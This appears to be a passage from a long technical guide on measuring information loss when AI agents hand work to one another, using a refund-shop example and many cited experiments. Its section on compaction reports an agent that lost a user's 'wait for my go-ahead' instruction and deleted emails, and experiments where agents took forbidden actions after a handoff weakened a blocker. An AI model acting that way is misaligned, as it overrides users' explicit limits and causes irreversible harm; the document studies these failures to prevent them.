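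All of these rules depend on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Shaikh proves that when the agent uses the short-sighted threshold, inaccurate beliefs add at most L times the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities to the expected cost. If the refund agent's estimates were off by 10 points on average, that would be at most $5 per claim. He also simulated failing runs that look like successful ones. As their share of the failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of cases the agent escalated fell from 47% to 37%. Fewer escalations can therefore mean that an agent has become worse at recognizing trouble.

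The only test on real models is small. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model could hand over any of 257 short programming tasks to a 7-billion-parameter one. Alone, the small model solved 62% and the large one 81%. When the small model handed over as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, it handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 75%. The two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model working alone. Routing tasks only after the small model had finished needed 41% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although the large model uses more computation per token, so they understate the computation both approaches need. The test also used a constant threshold, so the benefit of the step-by-step policy remains unproven outside the simulation.

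Replacing the senior model with the payments officer would change when the agent should ask. Stopping early mainly saves the junior agent's computing, which matters much less than the officer's time, so the agent should usually keep investigating while a search might still settle the matter. It has to ask before the payment is made, because asking afterwards can't prevent the loss. But if only the officer knows the coffee machine limit, more searches won't reveal it and waiting doesn't help. To apply the stopping rule well, the agent first has to recognize whether a search could fill the gap or only the officer can.

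## Measuring what is lost when one stage hands work to the next

In the coffee machine run, the gathering agent opened a policy page that had a blank where the limit should be, but did not mention the blank in its note to the next agent.

Two different faults could produce that note. The gathering agent may never have understood that the blank mattered, or it may have understood and not said so. A template with a field for open questions might help an agent that leaves things out, but an agent that saw nothing wrong would leave the field empty. We can't tell from the trace which fault occurred, because it shows only that the policy page was in the agent's input.

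### What real tasks can show

In real work, researchers cannot observe what the writer of a note knew, so they usually measure how much work the note saves its reader. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 real software repairs. A second agent then took over the half-finished code, either with nothing else or with the full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields. Across three successor models, the log and the notes cut the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59% compared with the code alone. The share of repairs completed rose less, by 1 to 15 percentage points, and for two of the three models the gains from notes were not statistically significant.

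Losing part of its history can make an agent do more work without changing its final score. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) deleted the older part of an agent's history during planning tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with its full history and 85% after the deletion, a difference well within chance, but its lookup calls rose from 21 to 64. The same deletion caused no such rise in ALFWorld, where an agent can look at the room again.

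The refund shop could count repeated searches in the same way, but a low count would not prove that a note was good. In the coffee machine run, the note left out the fact that mattered, yet the count was zero because nothing in the note gave the recommending agent a reason to reopen the policy page.

### Games whose rules fit in a note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided the problem by building 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules that the experimenter knows. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move. Nothing on the screen explains any of this. An agent plays one "life" of 13 to 60 moves, and its score is the highest of five marks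 it reaches.

The rules of each world consist of five to eight facts, 323 across all worlds, and each fact has a multiple-choice question. The rules also fit into a "designer's note" of at most 300 characters, so an agent's own 300-character note has room for all of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without the designer's note and 95.8% with it. An agent that fails therefore lacks knowledge rather than skill. The layout and starting values change with each life, so a successor gains nothing from a list of its predecessor's moves.

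Liu compared six conditions. The middle four in the table each consist of eight lives played in sequence. "Record" means the screens and actions of earlier lives, without the agent's reasoning.

| Condition | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of each note has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far |
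| Record relay | The full record of earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | All the rules |

Relay is the ordinary handoff, in which eight agents play one life each and every note after the first builds on the note before it. Write S, R, C, F, M and O for the average scores in the order of the table, with lives 5 to 8 counted for the four sequences. The handoff loss is M − R, the advantage of one agent with its whole history over a chain of agents with notes. It splits into three parts:

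M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

- M − F is the effect of changing the agent. Memory and Record relay provide the same screens and actions, but only the Memory agent lived through them.
- F − C is the effect of compressing once. The next agent gets 300 characters instead of the record.
- C − R is the effect of compressing repeatedly. The notes have the same limit and answer the same request, but in Relay the writer has only the last note and one life to work from.

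Solo and Oracle are the two ends of the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 in Solo, 3.77 in Relay, 4.41 in Memory and 4.96 in Oracle. Its history added 2.45 marks (Memory minus Solo), of which 0.64 (Memory minus Relay), or 26%, did not pass through the notes.

### Most of the loss comes from summarizing summaries

All six models lost part of what they had gained from their history when they passed it on through notes. The loss ranged from 19% of the gain for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. After eight lives, a chain of agents had reached the level that a single agent reached after two and a half to four.

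Liu ran all four sequences on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most. The figures are in marks:

| Model | Handoff loss | Compressing repeatedly | Compressing once | Changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Changing the agent caused no detectable drop in performance. A new agent with the full record did about as well as the original agent, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the margin of error runs from −0.57 to 0.53 marks, so a small drop is still possible.

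When the writer of each note could read the full record, the two strongest models recovered 82% and 70% of their loss without longer notes. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarizing a full record.

The choice of worlds probably inflates these percentages. Liu picked the ten with the widest gap between Memory and Relay, and part of any such gap is luck, such as a few poor Relay chains. New runs under another condition would therefore seem to recover some of the loss even if the condition had no effect. Across all 56 worlds, without this selection, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61%. Rewriting each note from the record was still the most effective remedy among those that kept notes to 300 characters.

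Giving the note writer instructions was not effective. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 on its ten worst worlds with ordinary notes, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that are still unexplained. A writer with the full record scored 3.47 with 300 characters, and a longer note did not improve that score.

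The loss was also larger in worlds that took longer to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in worlds that it could solve alone within two lives, and 1.01 in those that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. The blank limit in the refund shop is visible on a single page, so it is like the worlds where almost nothing was lost. If the gathering agent drops it, repeated compression isn't the cause.

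The shop should expect this kind of loss in knowledge that builds up over many claims. Suppose one courier's system records every delivery two days late. An agent that has seen only one claim and one inherited note has little reason to mention that the customer's dates don't match the courier's. After twenty claims the shop has ample evidence of a fault, but each agent has seen at most one piece of it. If the shop stores the claim records and gives them to the agent that updates the running note, that agent can find the pattern.

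On longer and messier work, the full record may not be enough. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 739 unfinished tasks, such as an order whose delivery address another agent had already updated. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of tasks when given the full history, and on 85.3% when given the correct current state of the task. Supplying that state gives away part of the answer, so some of the gap is artificial, but the model evidently had trouble working out from a complete record what was already settled. A summary with fixed fields did better than one in prose, at 52.1% against 42.8%.

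### Grading a note fact by fact

Scores show that information was lost, but not which information. To find out, Liu gave each note to a separate reader model with only the questions for that world. The reader's answers show whether the note states each fact correctly, states it incorrectly or omits it. Two reader models agreed on 91% of 1,591 of these judgments, with a kappa of 0.81.

GPT-6.1 Sol correctly recorded 30% of the facts in its ordinary notes after the first life and 50% by the fifth, with no improvement after that. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, so the chain mostly preserved earlier conclusions and seldom reached new ones.

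These grades are the best evidence on whether the writer left facts out because it didn't know them or knew them but didn't state them. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the highest loss, GPT-6.1 Sol stated 24% of the facts in ordinary notes and 47% when it could read the full record. The model, the limit and the request were the same in both cases, so poor note-writing can't explain the difference. The model left those facts out of its ordinary notes because it had not worked them out.

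The other 53% remain ambiguous. GPT-6.1 Sol may have failed to work out those facts even with the record, or it may have worked out some of them but omitted them as not worth the space. Asking the model the same questions would test this more directly, because any fact it could state but had not included in its note would be an omission rather than a failure to work it out.

The method needs a list of facts that exists before anyone writes a note. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) used a script of facts about fictional users to check what several memory systems had stored. The systems got 24% of questions wrong when they had stored the relevant fact badly, compared with 2% when they had stored it cleanly. This is a correlation, since the systems differed in other ways too, but it suggests that grading the notes can predict failures.

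### A condition can survive as a mention

Grading a handoff for facts can miss the loss of an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction", and it began deleting emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that she reportedly had to use the computer it was running on to stop it.

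In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails without permission in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction.

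Most of the harm therefore came from leaving the instruction out. But when the researchers repeated it in the next message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the gradual weakening of a rule's influence on an agent "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*.

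Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how this happens at a handoff. In one task, an agent must send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway. A grader that checks each fact separately would find the missing approval in the note and mark that fact as correct.

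To capture the difference, they describe a blocker with four fields:

| Field | What it records | In the coffee machine claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action must wait | Do not pay yet |
| Prerequisite | What has to be settled first | The cash limit for coffee machines |
| Owner | Who can settle it | The payments officer |
| Fallback | What the next agent may do meanwhile | Hold the claim and ask her |

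They then measure two properties of the handoff and one behaviour of the agent that receives it. *Preservation* means the handoff still blocks the action until somebody settles the prerequisite. *Deactivation* means the handoff has weakened or lost the blocker, for example by turning it into a caveat, postponing it, or dropping a field that the next agent needs. *Forbidden action* means the next agent chooses something the original record rules out.

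### From "must" to "maybe"

The experiment covers 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer model with the full record first identifies the blocker. A model then writes a handoff under some kind of pressure, and another model call reads the handoff and picks an action without access to the full policy. The reviewer was right in every episode, and the handoff writer could see its review. Sun and colleagues therefore varied how the writer passed on a finding it already had, whereas Liu varied how much the writer could know.

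In the control episodes the handoff carried the blocker forward directly. None of these 336 handoffs deactivated it, and no forbidden action followed. The pressures had very different effects. The middle column shows how each might read in the refund shop:

| Change to the handoff | A note with this fault | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the duty on without naming anyone | "Limit can be confirmed downstream" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
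| Several rounds of compression | "Order fine, policy checked" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated reassurance | "Everyone agrees this is low risk" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the blocker into an existing plan | "Pay today as planned, and note the limit" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing an earlier case | "We paid a similar claim last month" | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | "Limit: unknown. Status: open" | 27.8% | 0% |

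Repeated compression damaged more handoffs than passing the duty on did, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. One plausible reason is that the next agent takes a vague assurance that somebody will check as permission to continue, while a thin note just gives it no reason to stop. An evaluator needs to measure both the damage to notes and the harm from actions, because the two can rank handoff methods differently.

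The controls show that the changed notes, not the tasks themselves, caused the forbidden actions, but the percentages do not estimate how often real handoffs go wrong. The experimenters chose the pressures and built them into the handoffs, and they simulated the several rounds of compression in a single model response. They also told the reading agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats. When a handoff turned a blocker into a caveat, an agent that acted was therefore following its instructions, and an agent with a more cautious prompt would do better.

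The results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions in 216 episodes, so a test of final actions alone would give it a perfect score, even though 23% of the handoffs had deactivated the blocker. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in reasoning mode, the rate of forbidden actions was 58%, and 65% of the handoffs had deactivated the blocker.

### Repairing the note

If a weakened note causes the forbidden action, restoring the note should prevent it. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two reading agents, which makes 128 runs for each version. They then inserted the missing fields and ran the agents again:

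| Version of the handoff | Agent recognized the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

A separate comparison used newly written handoffs and restored one field at a time. The rate of forbidden actions was 81.2% with no repair, 73.4% with only the prerequisite restored, and zero with only the stop status restored. Telling the next agent what was missing therefore did little unless the handoff also said that the action had to wait.

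Besides adding a few sentences, the repair updated the status fields in the handoff and, when it inserted the fallback, replaced the recommended action. Part of the success comes from an agent following a corrected recommendation. The refund shop could make the same repair, but it would first need to know the correct contents of all four fields, which the experimenters knew from the start.

Deciding whether a note preserves a blocker also takes some judgment. The automatic checker relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff. A panel of five models, which were not told where each handoff came from, agreed with the checker's overall verdict in 93% of cases. They agreed in only 65% of cases on whether the note named an owner, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

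### Why a safe action can hide a damaged note

The same 64 handoffs also show that an agent can act correctly on a bad note. This time the researchers left the notes unchanged, so 95.3% of them still deactivated the blocker, but told the reading agent to check whether it could see an authorization for the action. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter instructions, such as one to request human approval, reduced it to zero.

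The check works because the agent refuses to act without visible permission, whatever the note contains. This is a sound safeguard and much easier than repairing every handoff, but it protects only the agent that has the instruction. Anyone else who relies on the note, including a later agent, an auditor or the officer, still gets the weakened version.

In the refund shop, this could make the human check fail. Suppose the payment agent sees no approval, stops, and asks the officer, as it should. It builds its approval prompt from the damaged note, so the officer can't tell that the limit is missing and approves the overpayment. This run would count as a success in a test that ended when the payment agent decided to ask.

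Keeping a separate list of conditions offers some protection. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's standing instructions and attach them to every summary, so keeping them no longer depended on the summarizer. This kept over 90% of the instructions, whereas no ordinary summarizer kept more than 29% of those in a set of real coding tasks. But the model reads only what the user writes. The blank limit came from a policy page, so the shop would also need an agent to add conditions it finds while working.

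### One refund note, graded

Suppose the gathering agent writes a better note than before: "Order confirmed, $180, delivered five weeks ago, no earlier refund. Limit for coffee machines not listed; can be confirmed later." An evaluator with the trace can list seven things that the next stage needs and grade the note against them:

| What the next stage needs | In the note | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cost $180 | "$180" | Right |
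| It was delivered five weeks ago | "delivered five weeks ago" | Right |
| There has been no earlier refund | "no earlier refund" | Right |
| The limit is unknown (prerequisite) | "not listed" | Right |
| Payment must wait for it (stop status) | "can be confirmed later" | Wrong |
| The payments officer can supply it (owner) | – | Absent |
| Hold the claim and ask her (fallback) | – | Absent |

The note gets four of the seven facts right, and it passes any test that checks only whether it mentions the limit. But it deactivates the blocker by Sun and colleagues' definition, because "can be confirmed later" lets the payment go ahead first. The three facts it misses therefore matter far more than the four it gets right, and an average over the seven rows would hide this. The shop should report the blocker fields separately from the ordinary facts.

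The agent could have kept its message short and still included all seven points. This version uses fewer than 300 characters: "Order confirmed: $180 coffee machine, delivered five weeks ago, no earlier refund. Policy gives no cash limit for coffee machines. Do not pay until the payments officer supplies it. Until then, hold the claim and ask her."

Some notes also need the inputs to a calculation. Suppose a customer returns three items and the note reads only "refund due: $96". If the officer objects that one item was counted twice, the next agent can't work out the correct sum without the prices. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with notes that carried a wrong conclusion forward. On tasks from τ-bench, a correction that pointed out the error led to the right action at most 14% of the time when the note kept only the conclusion, and 60% to 100% of the time when it kept the source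 information instead. Kwon constructed those notes by hand. In other tests, where a weak model wrote the notes from a one-line instruction, the recovery rate was lower, between 49% and 88%.

The shop still can't tell from the grades whether the gathering agent misunderstood the blank limit or understood it but phrased it badly. After the agent has sent the note, an evaluator could ask it whether the payment may go ahead and who could supply the limit. If it answers both correctly, the shop should change the note's format. If it answers that the payment may go ahead, the shop needs to change how the agent reads the policy or give that job to a better model. These questions may prompt the agent to notice the problem, so the evaluator should mix them with questions about settled facts. The evaluator should also put them all to a copy of the agent so that the answers don't affect the live claim.

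## How errors and team structure affect later stages

A false statement in a handoff note can do more damage than an omission, because later agents may build on it. Suppose the policy page sets a $150 refund limit for coffee machines, but the gathering agent writes $200. The recommending agent concludes that a $180 refund is within the limit. The payment agent then writes only "meets policy" in the approval prompt, so the officer has no figure to compare with the policy page.

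### Planting a false figure

An evaluator can measure how often this happens by planting a known false statement at an early stage and looking for it in every later output. Singh and Pawar (2026) did this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output.

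The experimenters altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then searched each stage's output for the false figures in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Stage | State of the false figure | Equivalent in the refund shop | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
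|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | "Limit: $200" | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst | Derived | "$180 is within the limit" | 60% | 73% |
| Writer | Narrative | "The claim meets our policy" | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer | Invisible | "Approve $180" | 51% | 67% |

"Invisible" is too strong a name for the last state, since the program still found two thirds of the false figures there. Both methods missed 24% of the false figures in the final report, but the Writer may have left some of those out. In a later experiment with a different model, 39% of the false figures disappeared from the final report without any checking. An evaluator should therefore record "dropped" as a separate state.

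An observer can estimate the probability that a claim changes state between stages from the share of claims in one state that have moved to another by the next stage. Singh and Pawar published the path of nearly every figure, so this is possible for two simpler states, findable and not findable. Of 337 figures that at least one method found in the Researcher's output, neither found 52 (15%) in the Analyst's. The losses were 13% from Analyst to Writer and 5% from Writer to Reviewer. Some figures also became findable again, including 13 of the 55 that both methods had missed in the Analyst's output, so these counts don't support Singh and Pawar's claim that the loss of detectability is nearly irreversible.

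### One chain, three places for a check

The transition probabilities in their model measure how often checking programs missed false figures in an experiment. One of these programs, or gates, stood at each of the three handoffs. It compared the numbers with the correct ones and flagged the ones for the next agent to replace. The gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. The model uses these "escape" rates as the chance of passing from each state to the next.

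Take 1,000 false figures. If the shop can afford only one gate, 246 get past it at the first handoff, 483 at the second and 893 at the third. With all three gates, the model multiplies the rates:

1,000 × 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 106

The first two gates alone would leave 119, so the third removes only 13 more. On these numbers, a check is most useful while the claim is still a plain figure that someone can look up.

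The multiplication is too optimistic because it assumes that the second gate is as likely to catch a figure the first gate missed as any other figure. Multiplying the confidence figures of dependent steps makes the same mistake. The first gate caught 75.4% of the figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates caught only about 15 of the 246 figures per 1,000 that the first missed. A program that can't match "71.2B" with "$71.2 billion" at one gate will probably fail at the next one too. The measured share of false figures left in the final reports was 16.2%, compared with the predicted 10.6%.

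The rate of 89.3% also makes the third gate look worse than it was. Judging by the error margins, each rate is a share of all 346 figures, but only about a quarter of them were still in the text at the third gate. The gate caught as many as 43% of those.

Flagging a false figure doesn't ensure its removal. The first gate flagged three quarters of the false figures, but 70% of all false figures were still in the Analyst's output. The share fell to 25% only after the second gate flagged many of them again. Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate. That is sensible, but they didn't test it alone, and the second gate may have mattered more than its few new catches suggest.

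### Why the check at the end hardly helped

With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. That fell to 58.4% with a check only at the end, and to 16.2% with gates at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

But the gates and the end check differed in more than timing. The gates passed corrections to the next agent, while no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it found. The end check could not have changed the report, so the difference of 2.3 points (eight figures) is probably due to chance. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction. The end check might then do reasonably well, since the program found 67% of the false figures in the final text of the first experiment.

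All the gates also had the correct numbers. The refund shop could give a gate the policy page, but when the page is blank, the gate has nothing to check against. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next agent removed the false figure without putting in the right one, which left gaps in the reports and lowered their average consistency score from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. The share of reports free of planted errors still rose from 19% without checks to 69% with them.

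The experiment supports checking a claim while it can still be compared with a source and someone can still act on the result. In the refund shop, this means comparing the limit in the gathering agent's note with the policy page. A second comparison just before payment would be useful only if the approval prompt still stated the limit.

### Five ways to organize the work

A chain like this is only one way to organize agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks:

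- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also message one another.

Coordination overhead is the extra work a team does compared with one agent. With T as the number of reasoning turns,

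overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Error amplification has two definitions. At the task level, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. At the trace level, it is the extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the text of the traces.

| Structure | Turns | Overhead | Trace-level amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
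| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agents 53.4%, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Task-level amplification, calculated from average failure rates, was 1.18 for the independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams.

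The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The percentages for teams below are relative changes from the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
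| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

In the financial tasks, agents could study filings, news and operations separately, and a lead agent could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, moves depended on earlier ones. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were already easy to see, and only the third agent did necessary work. The refund claim is closer to the Minecraft tasks because each stage depends on the previous stage's result.

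Kim and colleagues gave every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, so a system that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. But this budget can't have covered all the tokens used, because the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid team even though their success rates were nearly equal. Teams may therefore have used more total computation than the single agent, despite the matched budgets. The two benchmarks for software repair and command-line work also used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small differences in their results mean little.

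### Coordination measures that did not predict success

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark to see what predicts success. None of the five coordination measures had a statistically significant direct effect:

| Measure | What it counts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Extra turns | 0.61 |
| Message density | Messages per turn | 0.59 |
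| Redundancy | Similarity of the agents' outputs | 0.78 |
| Efficiency | Success divided by relative number of turns | 0.73 |
| Trace-level error amplification | Extra work from coordination failures | 0.66 |

Overhead and error amplification weren't significant predictors on tasks with more tools either. A few combinations of factors were, such as efficiency with the number of tools (p = 0.002), but that result did not remain significant when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The most robust predictor was how well a single agent did on the task. In most cases, teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks.

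A simple regression on model capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the coordination measures, the single-agent baseline and all the combinations raised this to 37.3%.

This doesn't show that spreading errors are harmless. The researchers gave each structure one value per measure and used it for every benchmark, so all hybrid teams had an overhead of 515%, whether they were planning or searching the web. Such a value adds little beyond identifying the structure, and it can't show whether a team with unusually high overhead on a task also did worse on it. The refund shop should measure overhead and errors in each run and compare them with that run's result, rather than use 17.2 or 4.4 to forecast its own error rate.

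### What splitting a decision can lose

Some of the loss from dividing work among agents follows from theory alone. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026), Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, of MIT and City University of Hong Kong, model a team as agents that share some information and pass messages towards a final decision. They prove that if no new information enters, the team can't do better on average than an ideal decision-maker who sees everything. This is because the ideal decision-maker could write itself the same message the last agent receives and act on it in the same way.

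They also calculate the exact loss. Let B be the full information, M the message, and Y the right answer, which is 1 if the shop should pay in full and 0 otherwise. Write p_B for the best estimate of the chance that Y = 1 from the full information, and p_M for the best estimate from the message. Under the Brier score, the loss from using the message is the average squared difference between them:

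Brier loss = E[(p_B − p_M)²]

(The paper adds up this difference over all possible answers, so with two answers its figure is twice as large.) Log loss penalizes a forecaster by −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Under this measure, the cost of the message is

log loss = I(Y; B | M)

which is the information about the right answer that is in the file but missing from the message.

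Suppose full payment is right for 90% of claims where the policy states a limit and 30% of claims where it leaves the limit blank. Half the claims are of each kind, and the note omits which kind a claim is. The best estimate is 90% or 30% from the file, but always 60% from the note. This difference of 0.3 raises the average Brier loss by 0.09, and the average log loss rises from 0.47 to 0.67. An agent with the file could pay the first kind, refuse the second, and be right on 80% of claims. With only the note, it can do no better than paying them all, which is right for 60%.

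Under log loss, the losses at successive handoffs add up. A longer chain doesn't necessarily lose more, because a handoff that passes on every relevant fact adds no loss.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own. A relay of three agents got 43.5% right, and a relay of five got 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The set-up was severe because only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent relay that agent was told not to answer it. A team in which every agent could read the question would lose much less accuracy. Passing on four probabilities instead of prose raised a three-agent relay's accuracy from 58.1% to 75.2% on 50 of the questions.

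An agent that checks the payment database can raise the limit because it adds new information, which a critic rereading the refund file doesn't. On questions about invented people and places, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On the ordinary questions, access to Wikipedia didn't help, presumably because the model already knew most of what it found there.

### When dividing the work can still help

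The proof compares a team with an ideal decision-maker that uses all the information it has, but real models don't use all of theirs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reaches a similar limit in a different way, then examines what happens when a model fails to use all its information. If a model overlooks half of a long file, a team whose members each read part of it may use more of the file.

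In their tests on questions that need several facts, a single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget above 100 thinking tokens. They then damaged the context of Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the words were replaced with random ones, but a team working in sequence did better when 70% were replaced. Masking 70% of the words had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences or deleting words didn't put the team ahead. A team therefore helped mainly when the context was badly corrupted, which is rare in an ordinary refund file.

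Length can have a similar effect as a run's history grows. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), Anchan and Sen set the growing cost of a long context against the cost of handing over. They measure both as −ln of the chance of success, so that the costs of successive steps add up. Suppose an agent is checking a ledger, and each transaction it has already read adds 0.002 to the cost of the next. Handing over to a new agent costs 0.02 in lost information, and reading the note costs 0.0015. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the team wins when the number of transactions exceeds

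2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. With a flat error rate, one agent should handle ledgers of any length.

Those figures are illustrative, but the researchers also measured them for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They predicted that a team handing over every five transactions would start to win at ten transactions. It won at 20, 50 and 100, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe where the team started to win.

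In a separate test, the same model's arithmetic was about as accurate after 63,000 tokens of unrelated text (6% wrong, compared with 5.5% without the text). But in 25.5% of cases with the added text, it left out the answer line that its instructions required, which never happened without the text. An agent working through a day's claims in one long context might still calculate every refund correctly but forget the rule about asking the officer. For a single claim of six steps, the context is short enough that the shop would have little to gain from using a team to avoid this problem.

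### When agents agree on the same mistake

A shop might instead have several agents judge the same claim and take a majority vote. If each agent is wrong 5.5% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote of three is wrong 0.9% of the time, and adding more voters brings the rate closer to zero. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Three might all fill in a blank limit with the $200 limit for microwaves, and the officer would have no warning.

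Anchan and Sen model this with a shared shock. With probability ρ, all the agents get the same result, right or wrong. Otherwise each is right or wrong independently. If ε is the error rate of one agent, then

error rate of the vote = ρε + (1 − ρ) × error rate of an independent vote

With ε = 5.5% and a correlation ρ of 0.12, a majority vote of three voters is wrong 1.4% of the time. Adding more voters cannot bring the rate below ρε, or about 0.7%.

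That floor depends on how the agents share errors, which the correlation alone doesn't show. The agents might err independently on most claims but nearly all fail on a few difficult ones. Under the worst such pattern with the same error rate and correlation, the floor is 3.1%. A fact from outside the group can correct those shared errors, but more votes can't.

The shop can estimate the correlation by giving two agents the same claims, whose correct answers it already knows, without letting them see each other's work. If each agent has an error rate of 5.5%, both will be wrong on about 3 claims in 1,000 if they err independently, and on about 9 if the correlation is 0.12. The shop needs many claims to distinguish these rates. It should include difficult ones, such as claims with missing limits, and report the results on those separately. Raw agreement can't replace this estimate, for the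 same reason as with annotators.

### Replacing one decision at a time

Planted errors show where a mistake spreads, but not how much a stage affects the final result. To measure that, an evaluator can replace one decision in the system, keep everything else the same, and rerun the same tasks.

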